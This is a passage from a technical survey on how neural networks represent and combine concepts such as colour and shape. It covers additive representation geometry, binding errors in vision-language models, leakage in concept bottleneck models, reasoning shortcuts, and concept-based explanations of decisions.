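Uselis and colleagues assumed that a network generalises to every combination of concepts and asked what its representation must then look like. Their argument concerns linear classifiers that, like linear probes, predict concepts from a fixed representation. The classifiers are trained with gradient descent, the standard training method, and each concept has two values, such as red or green.

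They set three requirements. The classifiers must be able to express every combination of answers. After training on any permitted set of combinations, they must be right about all combinations. Retraining them on a different permitted set must leave their predicted probabilities unchanged, a condition the paper calls *stability*. A permitted set can be one combination plus the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. The result also holds if the permitted sets are all sets that contain one more than half of the combinations.

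Under these conditions, the representation $z$ must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changes in different concepts must be at right angles:

$$z_{\text{colour, shape}} = u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{shape}}, \qquad (u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{green}}) \perp (u_{\text{square}} - u_{\text{circle}})$$

The representations of the red square, green square, red circle and green circle then form the corners of a rectangle. Three corners determine the fourth, just as three scores determined the fourth in the additive example.

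The proof uses the known fact that when a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent gradually turns it towards the position that leaves the widest gap between them. Stability requires the colour boundary to stay the same whichever combinations the training set contains, and this forces every training point to the edge of the gap. Changing the shape therefore moves a point parallel to the boundary. The lines from green square to red square and from green circle to red circle both cross the gap at right angles. Both are as long as the gap is wide, so they are equal and parallel, which means that each representation is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Changes of shape run at right angles to these lines. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse in the same setting, that a representation with this structure generalises.

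Stability is a stronger assumption than accuracy. A classifier names the colour correctly if it puts each point on the right side of the boundary. If the rectangle leaned slightly, so that its corners were 80 and 100 degrees, a suitable boundary could still separate red from green perfectly. The word "requires" in the paper's title therefore applies to this stricter standard. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They also point out that in the theory, classifiers are retrained on top of a fixed encoder, whereas in practice the encoder learns from one particular set of images.

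Linear classifiers need a representation with at least $k$ dimensions for $k$ concepts, however many values each concept has. Two dimensions could therefore be enough for the nine images, laid out as a three-by-three grid. But the three colours then lie along a line, and no single straight boundary can separate the middle one from both its neighbours, so a yes-or-no probe can't pick it out. A classifier that compares scores for the three colours still can. This may be why networks that Uselis and colleagues trained with yes-or-no losses needed roughly $2k$ dimensions.

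### How close existing models come

Uselis and colleagues then tested existing image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned images, while DINO learns from images alone. To estimate the vector for "red", they averaged the representations of all red images, and did the same for every other value. They then discarded the dimensions the probes didn't use, put the rest on a common scale, and checked how well the sum of the vectors for each image's values predicted its representation.

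The sums explained 40–60% of the variation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles to each other. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 0 is an exact right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. These models therefore have part of the predicted structure, but the sums leave about half of the variation unexplained.

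To see whether the structure matters, the team trained probes on 10% of the combinations in three image collections and tested them on another 10%. Models whose representations were closer to a sum tended to name concepts in unseen combinations more accurately. The structure may not cause the accuracy, since better training could improve both. Designers can still measure the structure before they rely on a model's concepts in new combinations.

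### Which colour belongs to which shape?

Images with several objects raise another difficulty, because a network that simply adds up the features it detects can't distinguish a red square beside a blue circle from a blue square beside a red circle. Both give red + square + blue + circle. Working out which features belong to the same object is called the *binding problem*. People make binding errors too. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory that people combine features correctly by attending to one location at a time, and may otherwise attach one object's colour to another's shape.

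Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much a representation $Z$ reveals about $O$, the list of objects in a scene:

$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the objects before we look at the representation, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two scenes above are equally likely, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A list of colours and shapes doesn't reduce it, so the list contains no binding information. If the representation always makes one of the scenes 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain and the binding information is 0.53 bits. Researchers estimate the remaining uncertainty from a probe's errors. A poor probe makes it look larger, so the method tends to underestimate binding.

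Huang and colleagues applied the measure to vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of the image and often another that summarises the whole image. The summary vector contained less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together contained nearly all of it. Most of the binding information in the summary vector was encoded in products of pairs of its numbers, which a linear probe can't detect. A concept bottleneck that takes its scores from a single summary vector may therefore correctly detect "red" and "square" but not whether the square is red.

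### Binding errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models that answer questions in text can use all the image patches, but they still make binding errors. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that such models track objects with internal markers for position, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

Building representations from reusable parts helps a model with new combinations, but it may also contribute to the errors. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, using single letters in four colours. The model's representations of two letters were moderately similar if the letters shared a colour or a shape, as one would expect if it builds them from reusable parts. When it searched a crowded image for a green T, its attention went mainly to letters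 that shared one feature with the target, such as a green L or a red T. A separate code for every combination would avoid this confusion, but the model could not then recognise a new combination from familiar parts.

Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 images, each with 50 coloured letters, to say whether a target was present. One version answered directly, while the other first listed the position, shape and colour of each letter. The test used ten colour–letter pairs that had never been targets in training, though they could have appeared among the other letters.

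Both versions were nearly perfect when the image contained one target. With several targets, which should make the search easier, only the version that listed the letters remained accurate. The direct version had apparently learned a pattern specific to its training images. Counting gave a similar result. After training on images with up to ten objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on images with more. Listing objects one by one seems to help, but that version also received far more information in training, since its examples included every object's position, colour and shape. The method needs such lists for each new task.

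*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models confuse objects of the same kind in photographs. Its 524 images show groups of three to six similar objects, such as a row of cars in different colours, with questions like "What color is the leftmost car?" A wrong answer counts as a binding error if it is the colour of another car in the row, and as a different kind of mistake if none of the cars has that colour.

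| | Correct answers | Binding errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open) | 54.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 75.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (commercial) | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash (commercial) | 80.1% | 5.8% |

Stronger models made fewer binding errors, and for Gemini-3.5-Flash these were less than a third of all mistakes. Xu and colleagues emphasise that 77–85% of binding errors, depending on the model, involved a neighbouring object, which they take as a sign that nearby objects compete. However, most groups contain only three objects, so choosing one of the other objects at random would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time. Distance does have an effect, but a smaller one than the percentages suggest. The test also provides little evidence about colour and shape, because the objects in each group are of the same kind.

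Another approach teaches the simple concepts first and keeps later training from changing them. Abbaszadeh, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization*, taught a model four shapes from images of single objects. They then froze what it had learned about shapes and taught it "left" and "right" from images of two objects. This model was better than one that learned everything together at choosing between captions such as "cube left cone" and "cube right cone" for arrangements absent from training. The model was a simulated quantum circuit with 426 adjustable numbers, so ordinary networks may not benefit in the same way.

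### New values and new image styles

Networks handle new combinations of learned concepts well for single objects in simple images if the training set covers most pairs of values, but they don't do so reliably outside those conditions.

Generalising to values absent from the training data remains an unsolved problem. If a network has seen only red, green and blue, no training image determines $a_{\text{yellow}}$, and the additive formula can't supply it. In the tests by Camposampiero and colleagues, no network generalised properly at $c = 0$ on any of the six collections. Their networks chose from a fixed list of answers, and training never rewarded them for choosing a value that was missing from the training data. Schott and colleagues had trained networks to output numerical values instead, so a network could in principle have continued a trend from small and medium sizes to large ones,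 but their results were also negative. Anyone who wants to use "yellow" in explanations should therefore include yellow objects in the training data.

A change of image style differs from a new combination of concepts. A network trained on flat drawings might be shown a photograph of a red square, where the colour, the shape and their combination are familiar but the lighting, surface and background are not. The experiments on unseen combinations don't cover this case, because their training and test images came from the same collection. In the geometry that Uselis and colleagues describe, a change of style would be harmless if it moved the representation at right angles to the directions for colour and shape. Training on one style doesn't favour this arrangement. Named concepts alone don't ensure it either, since changed backgrounds also caused errors in the concept bottlenecks in the bird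 experiments of Koh and colleagues.

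## How can we tell whether a unit labelled "red" represents red?

Suppose a unit labelled "red" outputs 0.95 for red squares, 0.75 for red circles and 0.05 for shapes of any other colour. With a cut-off of 0.5, it correctly identifies whether each shape is red. But a later layer can apply a cut-off of 0.85 and use this unit alone to accept red squares and reject red circles. Anyone who checked only the yes/no concept values would see that both shapes are red, but not why the network treated them differently.

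### Extra information in a concept's value

This is an example of leakage, because the value for "red" also reveals the shape. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues observed leakage in jointly trained bottlenecks in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that it also occurs when the concept part is trained first, without reference to the task.

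The task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The bottleneck had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both was always "no". A classifier that used the true values could only guess, so it would be right half the time. A classifier that used the predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time.

A predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it also shows roughly where the image lies among the others. The predicted probabilities for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the digits' positions along the main direction in which they varied. Those positions alone were enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

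Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no properties, with the correct answer "yes" if at least two held. The bottleneck had units for only two of the properties. They scored predictions by the probability that a random "yes" example ranks above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing. Predicting from the true values of the two properties gives 0.875, but the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its units also predicted the missing property, with a score of about 0.75. An extra unlabelled unit didn't reliably come to represent the missing property. In a further test, making the concept values uncorrelated didn't stop leakage, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

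Converting every value to yes or no before the decision removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. The network was highly accurate with probabilities, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with yes-or-no values, as it should. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) describe the underlying trade-off, in which training the final part on predicted probabilities improves its answers but makes the concepts less accurate and corrections less useful. They name an insufficient set of concepts as one cause.

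Yes-or-no values can also carry unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined at random, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Each value reveals little about an image, but many together can encode it.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that not all leakage is undesirable. Leakage can be informative. If a network does much better with probabilities than with yes-or-no values, the concept list probably lacks something the task needs, and Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using this difference in performance to find better concepts. But an explanation that mentions only the listed concepts is still incomplete.

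Researchers also measure leakage directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures *concept-task leakage* by how much more the predicted value reveals about the answer than the true value does:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\max\{0,\ I(\hat v; y) - I(v; y)\}}{H(y)}$$

Here $v$ is the concept's true value, $\hat v$ is its predicted value and $y$ is the correct answer. $I$ is the information that one quantity provides about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose red squares, red circles, green squares and green circles are equally common, and the task is to identify whether the shape is a square. The true value of "red" provides no information about the shape. The unit that gives 0.95 and 0.75 reveals the shape of every red object. Half of the images show red objects, so the unit provides 0.5 bits out of 1 and its leakage is 0.5. A similar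 measure compares pairs of concepts.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task leakage scores of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Penalising what the concept doesn't explain

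Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so a unit could in principle encode the whole image. They add a penalty on

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

One test is whether the unit's value $Z_j$ provides information about the image $X$ beyond the concept $C_j$. If it provides none, two red objects can't get systematically different values because of their shapes.

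In practice, the penalty pulls every unit towards a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target $t_j$ is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and an image $x$ for which the unit computes $f_j(x)$ adds

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\big(f_j(x) - t_j\big)^2$$

to the loss, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. If red squares give 3.4 and red circles 2.6, both pay the penalty until they reach 3. The network also adds random noise with a spread of 1 to each value, which hides small remaining differences.

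One of their tests used Shapes3D, computer-drawn pictures of a single object in a coloured room. The labelled concepts were the object's colour and size, and the task was to name its shape. The table shows task accuracy and leakage, the fraction by which the concept units reduced uncertainty about certain unlabelled properties. These properties were the floor and wall colours for Shapes3D, and attributes left out of the concept list for the CUB birds and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

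| | Shapes3D: leakage | Shapes3D: accuracy | CUB: leakage | CUB: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

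In the ordinary bottleneck, the shape could be identified every time from units labelled only with colour and size. The strong penalty reduced accuracy to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes, so nearly all of the original accuracy came from leakage. The weak penalty left only 2.5% leakage about the floor and walls, but the shape could still be identified perfectly from the units, so a leakage score can be low even when the units reveal the shape. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty hardly reduced leakage.

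A second repair comes from Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. Their training maximises

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C)$$

where $Z$ is the representation before the concept layer, $C$ the predicted concepts, $Y$ the answer and $X$ the image. They applied it to six kinds of bottleneck. On the birds, the ordinary jointly trained version became more accurate, rising from 70.8% to 72.7%. A score for how much single units reveal about other concepts fell from 4.7 to 2.0, but a score for leakage spread across all the units fell only from 66 to 62. Accuracy also rose steadily as the team corrected more concepts, whereas the untreated version had dips.

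The evidence that this lowers leakage scores is stronger than the evidence for the theory behind it. The term $I(X; C)$ penalises all information about the image, including whether the object is red, while the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues does not apply to information about the concept itself. Galliamov and colleagues also found that ordinary bottlenecks sometimes kept less information about the image than the treated ones, yet leaked more. They attribute this to the ordinary versions discarding useful information along with the rest. Results for different values of $\beta$ were inconclusive.

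### Corrections that fail on unfamiliar images

Some bottlenecks leak by design. In concept embedding models, for example, the list of numbers for each concept can also encode unlabelled properties. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to this extra information when images are unlike the training set. They added random specks to photographs of birds and animals and then corrected the concepts.

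When every concept was corrected, an ordinary bottleneck was as accurate on speckled images as on clean ones, because each correction sets a unit to the same constant in every image. The concept embedding model was still much less accurate on speckled images, because correcting "red" selects the list of numbers for red, but the network still computes that list from the speckled image. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*.

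Their own model, MixCEM, splits the list for each concept into a fixed part $\bar c$ and a part $r(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$c = \bar c + \big(1 - H(\hat p)\big)\, r(x)$$

$H(\hat p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of the predicted probability $\hat p$ for the concept. The image-dependent part keeps 71% of its strength at $\hat p = 0.95$, 19% at 0.75, and none at 0.5. Networks tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images, so this scaling is meant to weaken the image-dependent part when it is least reliable.

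On clean bird photographs, with a quarter of the usual concepts, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the concept embedding model and 56.5% for the ordinary bottleneck. On speckled animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than the concept embedding model's. Without corrections, though, it identified only 29.7% of the birds when 5% of pixels were corrupted. The method depends on the network detecting that an image is unusual, since a confident mistake would keep the misleading information at nearly full strength. If the damage also hides a concept from the expert, the expert can't correct it.

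### Concepts that occur together

A "red" unit could also respond to something that usually accompanies red in the training images, such as a square shape. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher tested this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), using computer-drawn images that each contained two to four of six 3D shapes. Two of the shapes always appeared together in each training set, but all six varied independently in the test images.

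When cubes and toruses (ring shapes) always appeared together in training, the network was right about the torus in 100% of the test images but about the cube in only 44%. This is almost exactly the score expected if the "cube" unit detected toruses. If each image contains two, three or four different shapes, and these numbers are equally common, cube and torus are both present or both absent in 44.4% of images. Other pairs gave less clear-cut results. For example, after training with cubes and spheres together, the network was right about cubes 66% of the time and about spheres 78% of the time.

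Weaker correlations did less harm. In a closer study of one pair, accuracy for one of the shapes fell only when the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at lower correlations.

For real photographs, Heidemann and colleagues suggest comparing a unit's accuracy on two sets of test images: those where its concept and another are both present or both absent, and those where only one is present. A "red" unit that detects red should do equally well on both sets. On the CUB bird images, the gap in accuracy was largest for the most strongly correlated concepts.

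The comparison can miss problems. In German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 often occur together. The unit for "number 1" was about equally accurate in both groups, but erasing the 1 from a sign hardly changed the unit's value, whereas erasing the 2 did. The network may have used a more complicated combination of features that comparing concepts in pairs doesn't reveal.

To reduce the problem, Heidemann and colleagues trained a separate network for each concept and gave more weight to images with only one of the two concepts. They call the first results promising. But the weighting can't help if the training set has no such images, so someone has to add them, for example a red circle or a green square.

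### Evidence from the wrong part of the image

Saliency maps, which show which pixels affect a unit's value, give another reason for doubt. Margeloiu and colleagues applied them to bottleneck models trained on birds. The units for "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, and the units for "leg colour" didn't respond to the leg under any of the mapping methods tried. Both joint and independent training gave these results. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that a network could predict a concept about a body part without seeing that part.

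Saliency maps are unreliable, so it is better to change the image and see whether the prediction changes. Heidemann and colleagues erased a bird's bill, and the network still confidently predicted concepts about the bill. It remained confident about two of these, including that the bill was shorter than the head, even after they erased the whole head. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar result by Raman and colleagues, whose models kept giving values for concepts that a mask had completely covered.

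The way people label the images can encourage this. With species-level labels, for instance, a network can infer a bird's leg colour from its head. *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis (Furby, 2025), compared ways of arranging and labelling concepts, using images of playing cards, chest X-rays and birds. When concepts were correlated in the training data, a concept's representation could contain extraneous information and its value could depend more on unrelated parts of the image. With suitable data and training, however, the units responded to the relevant parts, so the failures on birds don't show that bottlenecks in general can't learn where a concept is. Designers can help a lot by labelling what each picture shows and by varying which concepts appear together.

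### Rules that leave the meanings open

In a *neuro-symbolic* system, a network extracts concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into a decision. The network can learn the concepts from the correct decisions alone, without concept labels. It can therefore learn *reasoning shortcuts*, which are wrong concept meanings that still produce the right decisions on the training data. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, conclude that such shortcuts are hard to deal with, which casts doubt on how far people can trust and interpret these systems.

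Suppose a network uses the rule "accept if red and square", but its unit labelled "red" detects squares and its unit labelled "square" detects red. Every decision is still right, but the explanation for rejecting a green square would be "it is red but not square". *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries like this one. In its addition example, swapping the meanings of 1 and 2 can leave every required sum correct.

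The swap is one of many possibilities. Suppose every object is either red or green and either square or circular, and the network treats all images of the same combination alike. Both units must output "yes" for red squares. For each of the other three combinations, they can output any pair of answers except two yeses, because the rule rejects all three combinations. Therefore, $3^3 = 27$ sets of meanings produce perfect decisions, and only one of them is intended. Further requirements reduce the number.

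| Requirement, besides correct decisions on all four combinations | Sets of meanings that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| The two answers must be enough to reconstruct the colour and shape | 6 |
| The "red" unit must also solve the task "accept if red" | 4 |
| Concept labels for red circles and green squares | 3 |
| The "red" unit receives only colour information and the "square" unit only shape information | 1 |

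Reconstruction requires a different pair of outputs for each of the four combinations of shape and colour, but a network with swapped labels also meets this requirement. Concept labels rule out the swap, but the network can still get the shape or colour of a green circle wrong if no green circles are labelled. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) connects shortcuts to the best solutions of the training objective and discusses the limits of both remedies. More training on the same decisions can't help when a shortcut is already one of the best solutions. Separate inputs are enough here only because the training data includes every combination. Without green squares, the "red" unit could output "yes" for every input, so that the decision depended only on the "square" unit.

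A few concept labels can help a great deal if images of the same concept already lie close together in latent space. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method in which the network compares new images with labelled examples that serve as prototypes. With one labelled example per concept, the method raised a score that combines missed and false detections from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on one with simple coloured shapes. Designers should therefore label at least one clear example each of "red" and "square" if they can.

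### Concepts read from finished networks

When someone reads a concept from a network that has already finished training, its meaning depends on the examples used to find it. This applies to concept activation vectors. Suppose 90% of the examples of red are squares and 90% of the examples of green are circles. If each representation is a colour part $u$ plus a shape part $u$, the difference between the average red and the average green example is

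$$(u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{green}}) + 0.8\,(u_{\text{square}} - u_{\text{circle}})$$

A direction computed this way points almost as much towards "square" as towards "red". Moving an image's activations along it would raise the score of a class that depends only on shape, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses colour. A classifier trained to separate the examples may reduce the "square" component, but training on these examples is unlikely to remove it completely.

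Synthetic images make such errors easier to find because the researcher controls every property. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson et al., 2024) uses synthetic images of shapes, colours and textures, and gives recommendations for using concept activation vectors. To check "red", a researcher can vary shape and texture while keeping the colour fixed, and see whether the images' activations move along the supposed colour direction.

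Post-hoc bottlenecks base the whole decision on directions of this kind, but their accuracy is weak evidence that the directions match their names. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that random directions, which have no meaning, could give competitive accuracy. This is possible because a later classifier can recover the original activations from the concept values. Suppose the activations vary in only two ways, $a$ and $b$, and two random "concepts" measure $2a + b$ and $a - b$. If their values are 5 and 1, the classifier can recover $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. With more dimensions, it needs at least as many random directions as there are independent ways in which the activations vary.

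Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore judge a concept by how well its predicted values match the true ones on images from the actual task. They identify two reasons why this match can fail. One is that the examples of a concept come from a different collection. A direction for "red" learned from photographs of cars may not work for birds, even though "red" means the same for both. A result from learning theory limits the error on the task's images:

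$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{examples}} + \frac{1}{2}\,d + \Omega + \lambda$$

$J_{\text{examples}}$ is the error on the collection that supplied the examples, and $d$ measures how much the two collections differ. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of images. $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single rule for both collections, and it should be small if the concept means the same in each. To estimate $d$, the researcher trains a classifier to tell which collection an image's activations came from. If the classifier can do this easily, the concept values are less trustworthy.

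The other reason is that a vision-language model can make systematic mistakes when it labels images. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many images, but consistent ones become part of the concept. If the model applies the label "clouds" to every image that contains sky, the direction for "clouds" will also respond to a clear sky. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure both how common and how systematic the errors are, and report that their measures detect failures that task accuracy misses.

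### Tests before relying on a concept

No single test covers all of these problems, so before using "red" in an explanation, a designer should run at least the following tests on images the network didn't train on.

| Test | Result if the unit represents red | Problem a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaint a red object green | The value falls from "yes" to "no" | The unit responds to something other than the object's colour |
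| Keep the colour and change the shape, texture or background | The value stays the same | Leakage, or a cue that usually accompanies red |
| Compare red squares and green circles with red circles and green squares | Accuracy is equal in both groups | The unit uses shape to predict colour |
| Using only red objects, train a classifier to predict shape from the "red" value | The classifier does no better than guessing | Leakage |
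| Swap the labels "red" and "square" in the rules | Some decisions become wrong | The decisions alone can't show which unit means red |
| Replace all the concepts with random directions and retrain the final classifier | Accuracy falls clearly | Task accuracy provides no evidence about the concepts |
| Correct a wrong value for "red" by hand | The decision changes as the rule requires | The decision depends on information outside the displayed value |

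A designer should repeat the tests that change or correct individual images in the conditions where people will use the network, such as dim light or damaged pictures. Repainting an object is easy in computer-drawn images but harder in photographs, where careless editing can leave marks that affect the network. If editing isn't possible, the designer can collect photographs of the rare combinations instead. The classifier that tries to predict shape should also be able to find patterns more complex than a single cut-off, since a "red" unit might give middling values for squares and higher or lower ones for circles.

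## How are simple concepts built up into an explanation of a decision?

Suppose a network's units for "red", "octagon" and "letters" have passed tests like these, and the network classifies a photograph as a stop sign. Most people would explain that answer by saying that the sign is a red octagon with letters on it. The three concept values show that the sign has these properties, but they don't yet explain the network's decision, because they don't show whether it needed all three properties or used something else. Researchers have developed several ways to work out how the decision depends on the concepts.

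| Form | Explanation of the same decision |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | "Octagon" added 4.9 to the score, "red" 3.8 and "letters" 2.7 |
| Logic rule | Anything red, octagonal and lettered is a stop sign |
| Program | Find the octagons, keep the red ones, keep those with letters: one is left |
| Hierarchy | It is a polygon, and more precisely an octagon |
| Causal account | If it had not been red, the answer would have been different |

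### Contributions and rules

A concept bottleneck with a linear final layer provides the contributions directly, because its score is a weighted sum. Suppose the formula is

$$\text{score} = 4 \cdot \text{red} + 5 \cdot \text{octagon} + 3 \cdot \text{letters} - 10$$

and the values are 0.95 for red, 0.98 for octagon and 0.9 for letters. The score is 1.4, so the network accepts the sign.

The ranking of concepts by contribution depends on the reference point. The figures in the table are relative to an object that has none of the three properties. Relative to an average road sign, with values of 0.5 for red, 0.1 for octagon and 0.6 for letters, the contributions are 1.8 for red, 4.4 for octagon and 0.9 for letters. A weighted sum also assumes that a concept has the same effect whatever the values of the other concepts are.

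A logic rule states the conditions without the arithmetic:

$$\text{stop sign} \leftrightarrow \text{red} \wedge \text{octagon} \wedge \text{letters}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". *Entropy-based logic explanations*, a method by Barbiero and colleagues, trains a network so that such rules are easy to extract. For each class, the network learns a weight $\alpha_j$ for every concept, and the weights add up to 1. Training penalises their entropy, $-\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, which is high when the weights are even and low when a few concepts dominate. Four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. After training, the method drops concepts with negligible weight, converts the rest to yes or no, and records which combinations make the network output "stop sign". The final rule uses "and" to join the conditions within each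 combination and "or" to join the combinations.

This preference for short rules could change the explanation of the stop sign. Nearly every octagonal road sign is also red and lettered, so the rule "stop sign ↔ octagon" can be just as accurate. If the network uses that rule, the shorter explanation is faithful, while the longer one describes checks the network never made. The rule also depends on what the units detect, and the correlations that Heidemann and colleagues studied could lead the "octagon" unit to respond to letters.

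A rule extracted from a network summarises its behaviour, but the rule and the network can give different answers for some images. The *Deep Concept Reasoner*, which Barbiero and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this by using the rule itself to make the decision. For each image, small networks use concept embeddings, rather than single values, to determine which concepts are relevant to a class and whether each should be present or absent. The system then evaluates the resulting rule on the concept values. If "and" takes the lowest value, the stop sign scores 0.9, which is its value for letters.

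Because the system writes a new rule for each image, it could leave "letters" out of the rule for a sign covered in snow. But this flexibility also creates a loophole, because the embeddings contain more than the named concepts. The network could recognise the sign from unlabelled details and then choose a rule that happens to be true of it. That rule would not show the real reason for the decision, which would lie in how the network chose the rule.

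### Programs over objects

Rules about a whole image run into the binding problem, because they don't check whether the concepts belong to the same object. A street scene with a red triangle, a blue octagon and a lettered shop front contains red, an octagon and lettering, but no stop sign. A program solves this by finding the objects, keeping the octagons, then the red ones, then the lettered ones, and answering "yes" if any are left.

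The *Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, which Mao and colleagues published in 2019, answers questions about pictures. One part finds the objects, another translates an English question into a program, and a third runs the program. Its main test was CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with three to ten simple objects that differ in shape, size, colour, material and position. The system learned its colour and shape concepts from questions and their answers, without labels for individual objects. It rates how well each object matches a concept by degree instead of with a yes or no. An object's score is its lowest rating among the required concepts, and the highest-scoring object determines whether the answer is "yes".

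A person can inspect the result of every step, so if the program finds no stop sign, they can easily see whether the "octagon" step or the "red" step ruled it out. However, the program can only give the right answer if the system separates the objects correctly. Because the system learns the concepts only from answers, reasoning shortcuts can also give them the wrong meanings.

### Correcting a rule that relies on colour

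A network can also base its decision on the wrong concept even when it detects every concept correctly. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, studied this with CLEVR-Hans, a set of CLEVR-style scenes. In one class, every scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training images but not in the test images, so a network that relies on grey does well in training and worse on the test.

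Heatmaps do little to explain a decision in terms of concepts. Stammer and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits whose colours corresponded to their values during training. A convolutional network classified 100% of the training images correctly, but only 23% of the test images, where the colours no longer corresponded to the values. When the network misclassified a zero as a nine, the heatmap correctly highlighted the zero but could not show that its colour had caused the mistake.

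Their own system first turns a scene into a list of objects and their attributes, and a second network predicts the class from the list. To explain a prediction, it uses a method called integrated gradients to give each entry in the list an importance:

$$e_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of entry $j$, and $g$ is the network's output for the class. The method raises the whole list gradually from zero to its actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each entry along the way. This produces a table with a row for each object and a column for each attribute. For the misleading class, the table can show directly that "grey" mattered.

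A person can then return a corrected table $A$, with 1 for each attribute that should matter and 0 for the others. Retraining adds the penalty $\lambda \sum_j (A_j - e_j)^2$ to the usual loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. A person can also give a single instruction for every image, such as "Never focus on colour", which becomes a penalty on the output's sensitivity to all colour entries.

The table shows how many test images of the grey-cube class each network recognised, according to the technical appendix to *Right for the Right Concept* (2021).

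| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, corrected by marking image regions | 12% | 12% |
| Object-based system, corrected by marking attributes | 72% | 84% |

The correction also brought the explanations closer to the true rules, reducing their average distance from the correct tables from 4.99 to 1.37. In a version with seven classes, recognition of the grey-cube class rose from 78% to 88% for the object-based system and from 43% to 73% for the convolutional network. Colour was probably less misleading there because large grey cubes could also appear in other classes.

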